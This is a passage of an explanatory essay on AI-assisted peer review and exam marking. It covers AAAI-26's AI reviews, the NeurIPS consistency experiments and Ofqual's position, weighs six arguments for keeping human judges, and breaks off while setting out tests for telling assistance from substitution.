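# Human oversight of generative AI in peer review, research writing and the marking of student work

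## How experts assess research and student work, and where AI enters

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. In marking, teachers and examiners grade students' work. Both rely on expert judgement, meaning an evaluation that a qualified person forms after examining the work and can give reasons for. The stakes are often high, because a publication, a grant or a qualification depends on the result.

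Generative AI is software that produces text or other content on request. Here it mostly means large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text and which respond to instructions with text. An LLM can read a research paper and write something that looks like a referee's report. It can also use a mark scheme to give an essay a mark and a paragraph of feedback. Conferences, exam boards and universities now have to decide how much of this output to use and what a person must still do.

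Much of that decision depends on the difference between assistance and substitution. In assistance, a person uses AI but still forms the evaluation or argument, as when a reviewer reads a paper and then runs one of its proofs through an LLM. Substitution means that the AI output replaces an evaluation or argument that a person should have formed, as when a reviewer uploads the paper and submits whatever comes back. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, correct or overrule an AI output before it takes effect. A process with a "human in the loop" is stricter, because a person must act on each output before it counts.

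### From submission to decision

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides peer review into submission, review, rebuttal (the authors' reply), discussion, meta-review (a senior reader's synthesis of the reviews) and decision. At a journal, an editor runs these steps and picks the reviewers. In computer science, where conferences publish much of the important work, committees of senior researchers do the editor's job.

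The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, attached a clearly labelled AI review to every main-track paper that reached full review for its 2026 annual conference, AAAI-26. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first live use of AI reviews across a whole major conference.

Conference organisers have long used software to help match papers with reviewers. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains how AAAI-26 matched 22,495 papers to a pool of 24,854 reviewers. A text model compares each paper with each reviewer's past work and scores the match between 0 and 1. Reviewers also bid on the papers they would like, and the system raises the score to a power that depends on the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 1 for no bid, 20 for "not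 willing". A score of 0.5 therefore stays the same without a bid, rises to about 0.84 with an eager one and drops to roughly one in a million if the reviewer is unwilling. An algorithm then looks for the assignment with the best total score within workload limits, with penalties for pairs of reviewers who bid on each other's papers. The system does not use generative AI or assess the merits of the papers.

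Reviewers judge a paper's merits. They read the paper, check whether the evidence supports the claims, consider whether the work is new and important, and write a report with ratings. According to Wu and colleagues, until about 2023 automated tools handled only parts of this work, such as predicting acceptance from a paper's abstract and metadata. Then LLMs became able to process whole manuscripts and produce complete reviews.

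*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) identifies the model behind the AAAI-26 review system as OpenAI's GPT-5. The conference ran its reviewing between August and November 2025. As Biswas and colleagues describe it, the system first converted each PDF into plain marked-up text. It then assessed the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five separate stages, passing the results of each stage on to the next. The model could run Python code to test mathematics and code snippets when assessing evaluations and correctness, and could search the web for related work when assessing significance. The system then compiled a draft review, checked it for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. An automated quality check followed, and a person inspected its findings for problems such as ethical concerns or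 a leak of the authors' identities. The organisers had also run the five stages on 30% of the papers and looked over the output by hand before processing the rest.

The finished review listed strengths and weaknesses, but the organisers chose not to include a score or a recommendation, although LLMs readily produce both. In a study led by Verma, six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, used nine criteria, including the overall recommendation, to score 137 papers from a 2017 conference.

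At AAAI-26, each paper received at least two human reviews and one AI review in the first phase. Senior committee members read all the reviews and decided which papers to drop. The remaining papers received further human reviews, and their authors replied. The reviewers and senior members then discussed each paper and decided whether to accept it. Senior members also weigh disagreements between reviewers and hold a whole batch of papers to the same standard. Under AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), humans made every decision, and senior members had to remove any harmful content from the AI reviews.

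LLMs can also be used in these later steps. AAAI (2025) planned to have them summarise the reviewers' discussions for the senior members, and Wu and colleagues catalogue systems that draft rebuttals and meta-reviews. Biswas and colleagues mention two trials with narrower uses. In 2024, a trial at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, helped authors with their submission checklist, and in 2025, a trial at the conference ICLR gave reviewers feedback.

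AAAI has kept the AI review for its next conference, AAAI-27, which makes its final decisions in November 2026. In the first phase of the main track, AAAI supplements two reviews with one AI-generated, "non-decisional" review. Reviewers also use AI unofficially. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing, and some reviewers do so against the venue's explicit guidance.

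### From mark scheme to final result

National exams in England, mainly GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, follow a more regimented process. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, describes it in detail. Experts exercise much of their judgement before students take the exam. Examiners write new questions for each session, almost never trying them out on students first, and draw up a mark scheme, which sets out what earns credit.

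Mark schemes come in several kinds. An objective scheme specifies a single correct answer. A points-based scheme lists elements that earn credit, and the marker counts how many appear in the answer. A levels-based scheme describes performance at each level, and the marker decides which description best fits the answer, then chooses an exact mark within that level's range.

Markers next go through standardisation, training that brings their judgements into line with the mark scheme and with the principal examiner, the senior person responsible for the paper. Examiners also use standardisation to settle awkward cases, such as whether to accept a misspelling of "oxygen" or the chemical symbol. After that, marking the answer takes little more than matching. Marking an extended essay takes subject knowledge and experience, because the marker has to weigh meaning, structure, accuracy and logic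 while marking.

During live marking, the exam board may monitor each marker's marks statistically. It does not have the time or money to have every script marked twice, so a second examiner is unlikely to see a script unless a quality check selects it or somebody queries the result afterwards. When teachers and lecturers mark their own students' work, a colleague or outside moderator typically reviews a sample of the marks, a process called moderation. Students can usually appeal.

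Generative AI could supply the mark itself, though Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker. Williamson also describes more limited roles. An AI system can mark in parallel with an examiner, and if the two marks differ widely, the script goes to a second examiner or the first examiner gets more training. It can also flag answers that look atypical. In colleges and universities, AI tools usually propose a mark and draft feedback for the teacher to edit. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from an English awarding body, permits this kind of help if assessors review the output and stay accountable for the mark. In national exams, most scripts are handwritten, so software has to turn scanned pages into text before an LLM can process them, and this conversion can introduce errors.

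### What makes a mark a good one

Arguments about AI marking often use three terms from assessment research. The construct is the knowledge or skill that an assessment is meant to measure. Validity is how well evidence supports the way people interpret and use a mark or verdict. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent assessments of the same work agree.

Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of testing, has a stricter definition of reliability, which applies to a whole set of marks. It treats each observed mark as a true score plus error, and then

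reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed marks.

If students' true scores vary with a variance of 80 and unrelated errors add another 20, reliability is 80/100, or 0.8.

Marking can be reliable without being valid. A marker who gave history essays one mark for every hundred words would be perfectly consistent, but the marks would be a very poor measure of students' grasp of history. Williamson notes that several marks can be legitimate for the same essay, so it is better to speak of a marker's agreement with the principal examiner than of accuracy. The same is true, probably more so, of reviewers' ratings of a research paper.

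### How an LLM produces a mark

Given a stretch of text, an LLM computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To get a mark, someone writes a prompt containing the mark scheme, the student's answer and an instruction such as "award a mark out of 10 and explain it". Using these probabilities, the software extends the prompt one token at a time, and the added text includes a mark. The mark scheme stays in the prompt and does not become part of the model. An LLM generates a review of a paper in the same way.

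The same essay can get different marks because the software usually draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose the model gives a mark of 7 a probability of 60%, a 6 30% and an 8 10%. Ten runs on the same essay would yield, on average, six 7s, three 6s and one 8. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero the software should pick the most probable token every time, but Williamson cites research in which outputs varied even then. Providers also update their models, sometimes without announcing it, so an essay marked in May could get a different mark in June.

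Another weakness affects scripts that differ only on the surface. Swapping a word for a synonym can change an LLM's performance on a task, so two equally good answers may end up with different marks. Nor does the explanation printed beside the mark settle how the mark came about, because the steps that an LLM reports need not match the computation behind its answer. (Human examiners cannot give a complete account of their own thinking either, as Williamson acknowledges.)

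Automated marking is much older than LLMs and is well established for essays in the GRE, a test for entry to graduate school, and in TOEFL, a test of English. In the classical design, developers choose measurable features of a text, sometimes well over a thousand, such as its length or the complexity of its vocabulary. They then fit a statistical model that uses those features to predict the marks human examiners gave to a set of training scripts. In a simple model of this type, an expert can see exactly how each feature affects the mark, and the same essay always gets the same result. The weak point is the choice of features, because a feature such as essay length may improve the match with human marks without being part of what the test is meant to measure.

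Williamson compares this design with three later ones. In two, developers use human-marked scripts to train or adapt a neural network, a model with up to billions of automatically adjusted parameters. In the third, they only prompt a general-purpose LLM.

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on marked scripts | LLM adapted with marked scripts | General LLM with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
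| Can experts fully interpret how it produces a mark? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Do the marks depend on features relevant to the construct? | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
| Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Can its builders control the training data? | Fully | Fully | Only the marked scripts | No |
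| Possible bias learned from human marking? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible bias from other training data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The prompted LLM looks worst on almost every line of the comparison, but it needs only the mark scheme, and in principle one system could serve every subject. The other systems usually need many human-marked answers to the same question, or at least to similar ones. English exam boards rarely reuse a question, so no such answers exist before the exam. How reliable the prompted LLM's marks are is an empirical question, as it is for the other three designs.

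One entry in the table seems slightly oversimplified. A prompted LLM isn't trained on the marked scripts of a particular exam, so it picks up no bias from those marks. But it could still have picked up bias from human marking in its original training text, which may well have included graded essays. Exam boards cannot specify what that text contained.

### The workload

The pressure to automate comes mostly from volume. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, about one per paper. Reviewers, who are almost always unpaid, each had to take on several papers because every paper needs several reviews.

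AAAI grew even faster. Verma puts submissions to AAAI-26 at nearly 29,000, about double the year before, from 75,000 authors. Jenkins and Taylor (2026), in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, report more than 30,000 abstracts, nearly 26,000 submitted papers and around 70,000 authors. The counts presumably come from different stages of the process; 22,977 papers reached full review. The conference needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous year's. Biswas and colleagues point out that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers. Their AI system produced all its reviews in under 24 hours for less than $1 a paper, or less than $23,000 in total. OpenAI covered this by donating the computing credits.

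Teachers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of a lecturer who sets a 1,500-word essay for a class of 50, reads each essay once and writes 200 words of feedback on it. The lecturer reads or writes 85,000 words, about the length of a novel, for one assignment in one course. Most lecturers set several assignments and teach several courses. Companies that sell learning-management software already advertise AI grading tools built into the programs students use to hand in their work.

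## The arguments for keeping a human judge, and the replies

An AI review can cost less than a dollar, so a body that requires a human judge needs a good reason. Ofqual's rules require human judgement in marking decisions. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026) defends this position on several grounds, including bias, inaccuracy, opacity and what students expect. Some of these reasons would no longer hold if models improved enough, but others might. In *AI and exam marking*, Aloisi (2023), who heads research at the English exam board AQA, recalls an earlier post in which he argued that AI systems could not be good markers even when they are accurate.

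Six arguments for keeping a human judge come up repeatedly. All six oppose replacing the judge with an LLM, and almost none of them apply to an examiner who forms her own view and then asks an LLM to check it.

### Someone has to answer for the verdict

1. A verdict that decides a university place or a publication needs somebody who answers for it.
2. Answering for a verdict means explaining it when challenged, putting it right if it is wrong, and bearing some cost for carelessness.
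3. A model cannot answer for anything in this sense, since it has no job, licence or reputation to lose.
4. Therefore a person must give the verdict.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which show only that some person or organisation must take responsibility for the verdict. An exam board could take responsibility for marks from software, as it now does for marks from examiners whom students never meet. Individual examiners hardly answer to students, and most referees don't answer to authors, who usually don't know their names.

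Requiring a human signature may not help much. Williamson cites legal research that counts an AI system as the decision-maker whenever its output takes effect automatically. Under this definition, a person who approves the output without checking it, perhaps on an employer's instructions, is part of the automatic process. A lecturer who approves fifty proposed marks in ten minutes takes the blame for marks they did not decide.

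The organisation must still take responsibility for its marks, and an opaque model makes that hard. When an examiner marks badly, the board can re-mark that examiner's scripts. But if a model awards one absurd mark and nobody can work out why, the same fault might affect any script it has marked. Williamson asks whether people would then have to re-mark all of them. A board that could not do so would have accepted responsibility mostly in name.

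### Reasons and appeals

1. People whose prospects depend on a verdict have a right to the reasons for it, so that they can challenge it.
2. These must be the reasons that really produced the verdict, because a rationale composed afterwards can hide the mistake.
3. An LLM's stated rationale may not reflect how it arrived at the score.
4. Therefore an LLM's score and rationale do not give people what they have a right to.

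Decent evidence supports the claim about rationales. Naismith and colleagues, whom Williamson quotes, warned in 2023 that GPT-4's rationales for its ratings might be rationalisations of decisions that rested on "biasing features". GPT-4 is an old model, but Williamson also cites research from 2025 that supports the warning. Explainable AI, the field that tries to explain model outputs, has not solved the problem. Many of its methods build a separate model to explain the original one, and the explanations can be misleading.

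This opacity makes it harder to check that a mark meets Ofqual's rules, which require it to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer. An exam board can feed the whole answer into an LLM, but Williamson points out that, without further investigation, the board cannot rule out that the mark depended only on the first half. Bauckham (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, makes a related point about appeals in *Ofqual boss*. He regards a student's ability to challenge a mark as a basic principle behind public trust, and argues that AI marking makes it harder to scrutinise a decision and less clear what rights a student has to challenge it.

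The main reply is that this argument holds machines to a double standard. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues this. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people give unreliable accounts of why they decided as they did. An examiner who writes "lacks evaluation" beside a mark may sincerely believe that this settled it, when in fact tiredness or the brilliance of the previous script did. A regulator who demands the inner workings of a model is asking for something that no human judge has ever supplied. We accept reasons in terms of what a person believed and was trying to do, and Zerilli and colleagues hold that we should ask algorithms for explanations at a similar level.

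Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher, replied in 2021 that this compares the wrong things. People seldom make important practical decisions alone. Such decisions have a "social and institutional character" (Maclure's phrase, quoted by Williamson), and the institutions exist partly to make up for the known weaknesses of individual thinking. In marking, they do this through standardisation, monitoring and appeals. Jonathan Adams, writing about AI in medicine, adds that we can explain human decisions by the social environment in which people make them, which we cannot do for AI. An examiner's colleagues, who have the same training and work to the same norms, can read the script and say whether "lacks evaluation" is a fair description and whether it justifies 12 out of 20.

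This seems right about exams but less convincing about peer review. Conference reviewers get a form and some guidelines but no standardisation, and any correction comes from the discussion and the senior members. Even in exams, most scripts have only one marker.

The reply also gives the other side an argument, because an exam board could place a model inside the same institution, test it on thousands of scripts, monitor its marks and let students appeal to a person. Many of the institutional checks would then apply to the model as well. Some difference would remain, though it is one of degree and could shrink. An examiner who learns why a mark was wrong can apply the lesson to the next odd answer, while the effects of changing a model's prompt are hard to predict.

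Much of the dispute arises because "reason" can mean either a justification, which shows that the work merits the mark, or a causal explanation, which describes how the mark was produced. Most appeals need only a justification. A second examiner can read the script against the mark scheme and say whether a mark of 12 is defensible without knowing how the first examiner or a neural network arrived at it. The argument therefore gives strong support to human appeals but rather weak support to human first marking.

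The cause of a mark matters when a student suspects bias. If a model penalises a dialect, re-marking one script fairly doesn't help the other students who write in it. The way to find such a bias is to compare marks across groups, which can be done with human marks too.

### The right marks for the wrong reasons

The validity argument is that agreement with examiners is not enough to justify handing the marking to a system. Essay length, for example, can improve a system's match with human marks even though the test is not meant to measure it.

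The agreement breaks down when conditions change. For example, once students know that longer essays get higher marks, they can pad theirs. Williamson describes a parallel from outside education, in which Vafa and colleagues (2024) studied an AI model that found routes through New York. The model solved the routing problems without having built up a valid map of the city's streets, and its performance dropped substantially when the researchers introduced detours.

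According to Williamson, automated marks might predict human marks, complement them, replicate the way people mark, or improve on it. An exam board whose only evidence is that automated and human marks agree can claim only prediction, because a method that makes no sense as marking could produce the same agreement. Differences between two examiners reflect their individual quirks, but differences between an examiner and a machine may also be systematic, which can put one group of students at a disadvantage every time.

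A similar worry applies to reviewing. Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between responses, and Verma argues that this training gives the models values. The OpenAI models in his study, which included GPT-5 from 2025 as the newest, leaned strongly towards benevolence and tolerance of other people's views. These values suit an assistant, but a referee sometimes has to tell people that their paper isn't good enough.

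Defenders of AI marking reply, fairly, that human marks have never passed this test either. Examiners use shortcuts and their own idea of what a B looks like, and researchers do not fully understand how examiners arrive at a mark. Williamson quotes Bennett and Zhang, two assessment researchers, who think it unlikely that anyone could answer every validity question about human marking with a clear yes. Exam boards can also gather evidence beyond agreement by comparing results across groups of students, giving the system scripts designed to fool it, and having subject experts check which parts of an answer affected the mark.

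Ferrara and Qunbar (2022) propose a looser standard, which would accept automated marks as valid if a significant portion of the features behind them is explainable and relevant to the construct, and if the marks are at least as accurate as human ones. Nobody has settled how much counts as "significant". Williamson concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, so each qualification would need its own evidence. The validity argument therefore still requires evidence, but an AI system could in principle meet that requirement.

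### How much human judges disagree

The opposing case begins with two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. To form the committees, they split the reviewers at random and divided the senior members by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*.

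*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. This time they drew a separate random split for each duplicated paper and did not tell the committees that a second copy existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
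| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random baseline is the probability that two committees disagree on a paper if each accepts papers at random with probability p, which is 2p(1 − p). In 2021 the average acceptance rate for the duplicated papers was 22.7%, so the baseline was 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but not hugely less. A fresh committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

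The two 2021 committees rarely agreed on which papers were best. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other chose 25, with only 3 papers in common. The headline figure of 23.0% may understate how often the committees disagreed, because it counts as agreement 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%.

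Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement comes from. They modelled each reviewer's score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers recognise + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper.

Across about 6,000 scores, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share. The scores of accepted papers had no significant correlation with the papers' citations over the next seven years. For rejected papers, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations are a flawed measure of merit, but conclude that the process was good at identifying weak papers and bad at identifying strong ones.

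The consistency of exam marking varies a lot by subject. Exam boards monitor examiners by slipping answers into their ordinary work for which senior examiners have already agreed a "definitive" mark. Ofqual's *Marking Consistency Metrics: An Update* (2018) used the gaps between examiners' marks and the definitive ones to estimate how likely a candidate is to get the grade that definitive marking would have given. The probability ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification. Near a grade boundary, a difference of one or two marks is enough to change the grade.

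On these figures, a student's English grade or the fate of a researcher's NeurIPS paper depends heavily on who happens to read it. Human reviewers are also sometimes tired, careless or in competition with the author. Replacing a typical reader with an equally good machine would not lower the quality of the judgements. The machine would apply one standard to everyone and cost almost nothing, and researchers could test it far more thoroughly than they can test a person. Anyone who defends human judgement has to defend it as it currently works, including how much it depends on chance.

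### What the disagreement does and does not prove

Some of the disagreement reflects borderline papers rather than error. The 2021 chairs surveyed the senior committee members responsible for the split decisions and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the members called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that inconsistency falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if a weak acceptance and a near-miss rejection count as agreement. But in some cases one committee plainly erred, missing an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other found. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

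Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that if a process is going to make mistakes, varied mistakes may be better than uniform ones, because uniform mistakes keep affecting the same kind of paper. Rejected authors can try elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other venues, and one rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. If every venue used the same model, an author with an unusual paper might meet the same objection everywhere.

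Williamson reports an argument by Newton (2023) that the public likewise tolerates random errors in exam marking better than systematic ones. Qualifications exist to distribute opportunities by merit rather than bribery or connections. Bias directly undermines that purpose, while random error at least doesn't favour particular people. I doubt this would console a student who has lost a grade to bad luck, and it doesn't justify keeping randomness that an exam board could remove. But it does mean that a machine with fewer errors overall could still be the worse choice if its errors fell on the same people each time.

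### Limiting what any one judge can decide

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) think, in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, that the search for a better judge, human or artificial, misses the real problem. They collected ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines and asked whether anyone could verify a reviewer's judgement on each one at the time of the decision. The answer was a fairly confident yes for only one criterion, whether the paper reports everything it should. Reviewers have partial evidence for five others, including technical correctness and reproducibility, but no reliable ground truth at that point for the remaining four (novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue).

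An AI reviewer trained on past reviews learns from human opinions of unknown quality, and its developers have only more human opinions to test it against. More training data of the same sort would not solve this problem. Even if a model reproduced historical decisions very well, this would not show that the decisions were right.

Their alternative is to limit how much influence any single judgement has before somebody has checked it. They propose four principles:

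- The person or system that writes a critique should not also turn it into a score or recommendation.
- A second evaluator should check whether an influential judgement is clear, supported by evidence and a correct reading of the paper.
- Authors and others should be able to challenge a judgement and get it narrowed, downgraded or withdrawn.
- If a poorly supported judgement influenced a decision, the record should show both the judgement and its correction.

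One version has two parallel tracks. In the first, an AI system writes a critique without a score, and human supervisors note where they agree or disagree with it and what it left out before forming their own view. In the second, human reviewers write the critiques, and an AI system gives each one the best-fitting rating and looks for unsupported claims. A chair receives the results of both tracks and decides.

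Wang and colleagues have tried this on one borderline submission, with ChatGPT-5.1, four supervisors and an experienced chair. All four supervisors found checking the AI critique easier than ordinary reviewing, but only two are reported to have consulted the manuscript. That is a little worrying, since it is hard to see what a critique leaves out without looking at the paper. One submission can show that the procedure is workable, but not whether it leads to better decisions. The principles seem sensible, and they apply equally to human and AI reviewers. They don't show that a human must write the critique, although in this design a human chair still decides.

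### Judgement and reckoning

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that many defenders of human assessment now rely on. Reckoning is calculation, at which computers excel. Judgement is deliberation by someone who is committed to getting things right about the world, takes responsibility for the result, and will abandon a rule when it doesn't suit the situation. The argument then goes:

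1. Assessing a paper or an essay requires judgement.
2. AI systems only reckon.
3. Therefore an AI system does not assess the work, however closely its marks match an expert's.

Williamson similarly argues that academic judgement is thinking about the product of somebody else's thinking, so a system that does not think cannot exercise it. She notes that even a weak human marker can understand the sentences in an answer.

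One objection is that the argument depends entirely on its definitions. If a model's marks and comments were as good as an examiner's in every case, a student might reasonably ask what she had lost by not being judged in Smith's sense. Another is that a lot of marking is already reckoning, since matching a short answer to the mark scheme takes hardly any deliberation. Whether LLMs understand language is also still disputed. Smith's book predates ChatGPT, and the research behind Williamson's position concerns models from 2025 or earlier.

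The argument is strongest where the rules fail. If a student solves a physics problem by a correct method that nobody foresaw, a good examiner sees that the mark scheme is at fault and raises it with the principal examiner. Similarly, a good referee may realise that a paper fails the usual tests because the tests are wrong. The argument depends on what models can do in practice, so it may not hold for a sufficiently capable model.

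The case for keeping a human judge rests partly on a moral claim that no test could refute. Some people think those who put years into a piece of work deserve an assessor who understands what the work meant to them and has something at stake in judging it fairly. Others only want the right mark. I don't think either side is confused. But the claim looks stronger for a doctoral thesis than for a page of short answers, and anonymous reviewing at a huge conference already falls well short of that standard.

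### Expectations and trust

Students spend years preparing for exams on the understanding that trained people will mark them. Ofqual calls these expectations legitimate and describes high-stakes qualifications as a social contract, in which students sit a standard test and employers and universities take the result seriously in return. If an exam board replaced its examiners with a model, it would break a promise to students. It might also devalue their qualifications, which are worth something only while people have confidence in them. Bauckham adds that even a technically perfect system could devalue qualifications if people did not understand how it worked or who was responsible when it went wrong.

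According to Raconteur's *Questioning the role of AI in exam marking*, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, invited schools in January 2020 to contribute essays to a study of AI marking. Seven months later, an algorithm for awarding A-level grades downgraded more than 40% of students, and the prime minister blamed a "mutant algorithm". The AI study went on hold even though the algorithm used ordinary statistics and had nothing to do with AI marking, which suggests that distrust of one automated system spreads easily to others.

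But expectations can change. An exam board could announce AI marking years ahead, so that new students would know about it when they started their courses. Takers of the GRE and TOEFL already accept automated scoring. Some people may trust a machine more, and Williamson lists greater perceived fairness among the motives for using one. Trust in human marking might also fall if more people knew the figure of 0.52 for English. A regulator should hesitate to cite public trust in defence of a system if that trust depends on people not knowing how the system performs.

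The promise to current students still holds, and any transition still has to be one that people understand and accept, but neither is a permanent reason for human marking. In peer review the corresponding duty is disclosure, because an author who submits to a venue that promises review by peers can fairly complain if a reviewer secretly pastes in a chatbot's verdict, even if the verdict is good.

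### Losing the experts, freezing the standards

The last argument is that AI marking could erode human expertise over many years. Examiners learn what a standard means by marking a lot of scripts. The same people later write questions, draft mark schemes and train newcomers, and they would be the ones to check an AI system's marks. If models take over the marking, fewer people will acquire this experience. Williamson lists the loss of expertise among the risks of AI marking, along with a narrowing or stagnation of the constructs that exams measure. Bauckham mentions that teachers may also lose the understanding of students' work that comes from reading it first-hand.

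Standards could stop changing because a model learns from the past. The risk is clearest with systems trained on old marked scripts or reviews. It is less direct with a prompted LLM, which can follow a new mark scheme each year, but somebody still has to notice when the old scheme no longer identifies good work. The problem may be worse in research, because what counts as an important contribution changes with the field and no one issues a new mark scheme.

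One reply is that keeping experts does not require them to mark everything. An exam board could have examiners mark a sample of scripts each year, and a conference could keep some papers for human reviewers only. Examiners with less routine marking might also have more time to write better questions. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because somebody has to pay for the sample, and no single exam board or conference would suffer all the harm if the supply of experts ran down. How quickly people lose skills when they rely on AI is an empirical question.

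### What greater accuracy would settle

If a model agreed with principal examiners more closely than any human marker did, in every subject and for every group of students, and could also handle strange answers and attempts to fool it, the validity argument would lose most of its force. The practical side of the argument from judgement would fail too, and the NeurIPS and Ofqual figures would become a strong case for using the model, at least where a mark scheme or a senior examiner provides a standard to compare it with. Novelty and significance would still have no ground truth, so nobody could establish that the model judged them more accurately than people do.

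The other arguments call for different remedies. Accountability requires an organisation with the money and knowledge to put errors right. Meeting people's expectations requires notice and consent. The right to reasons requires either models whose workings people can inspect or a competent person who can judge the work afresh on appeal. A more accurate model might still be completely opaque. The loss of expertise would probably get worse as models improved, because fewer people would see any point in doing the job themselves.

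These arguments justify having people set the standards, hear appeals, mark a sample, and run the organisation that answers for the results. None of them shows that a person must mark every script or write every review. Only the moral claim about judgement could show that, and it persuades only those who already think being judged by a person matters in itself. For now, the case for a human verdict each time rests mainly on the weaknesses of current models and the promises institutions have made.

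## Where assistance ends and substitution begins

A conference that promises authors a human verdict has to tell its reviewers which uses of AI would break that promise. Most use falls between running a spell-checker, which few people object to, and uploading an unread paper and submitting the output, which hardly anyone defends. There are at least four ways to draw the line: by the task, by the order in which the work is done, by how much the verdict depends on the tool, and by whether the person can answer for the result.

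A reviewer might read a machine-learning paper about a new training method, like the idea, find the experiments thin and get stuck on one step of a proof. She might then ask an LLM to explain the step, list the paper's weaknesses, turn her notes into a review, and suggest a score out of 10.

### By task

Most rules sort uses by task, allowing AI to help with language and background but not with evaluation. Under these rules, asking for an explanation or help with drafting counts as assistance, while asking for a list of weaknesses or a score counts as substitution. Reviewers can follow these rules easily because they know what they asked the AI to do.

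Tasks that sound harmless can involve evaluation. Suppose a reviewer asks an LLM to explain a puzzling step in a proof, and it replies that the step follows from an earlier lemma. If she moves on without checking, she has accepted the LLM's judgment that this part of the proof is correct.

Summaries raise the same problem, because anyone who summarises has to decide what matters. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who help run AI and human-computer interaction conferences. One of them complained that when AAAI used AI to draft summaries of reviewers' discussions, there was no way to tell the system that one review was terrible and should not count. A person writing the summary would have quietly given that review less weight.

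An LLM that drafts a review from a reviewer's notes is giving only language help if the notes already contain the reasons for the reviewer's judgement. With notes such as "only two datasets, baseline not tuned, so the speed-up may disappear", the LLM only has to supply the wording. If the notes read "weak experiments", it also has to find the reasons, which is most of the work of reviewing.

### By order

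An order test requires the person to form a judgement before seeing the AI's. Its main purpose is to avoid anchoring, where a first number or verdict pulls a later judgement towards it. If our reviewer has written down a 5 before the LLM suggests a 7, she at least has a record of what she thought.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, described two imaginary reviewers in a 2023 blog post, *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*. Dr Hal, daunted by a pile of grant applications, feeds them to an AI tool and uses its assessment as the starting point for his critique. Dr Smith reads all the applications, then uploads sections of them and asks for a first draft. NIH forbids both practices, but only Hal clearly fails the order test. Smith had the chance to form a view first, although an unwritten view is easy to give up after reading a fluent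 draft.

ICML, a large machine-learning conference, applies the order test in a sample workflow for its 2026 reviewers. A reviewer may ask an LLM clarifying questions while reading. Then, without the LLM, she summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, records her overall judgement with three main reasons, and writes questions for the authors. After that she can use the LLM to polish the text.

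A reviewer can evade the order test by writing a careless verdict first and then replacing it with the LLM's. The test can also hinder good reviewing. A reviewer who learns early that another group published the same idea years ago will read the paper better, wherever the information came from. Wang and colleagues deliberately break the order in one track of their procedure, where supervisors start from an AI critique.

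### By dependence

Under the dependence test, a tool has substituted for the reviewer's judgment if the reviewer would have reached a different verdict without it. The test can mistake assistance for substitution, or the reverse.

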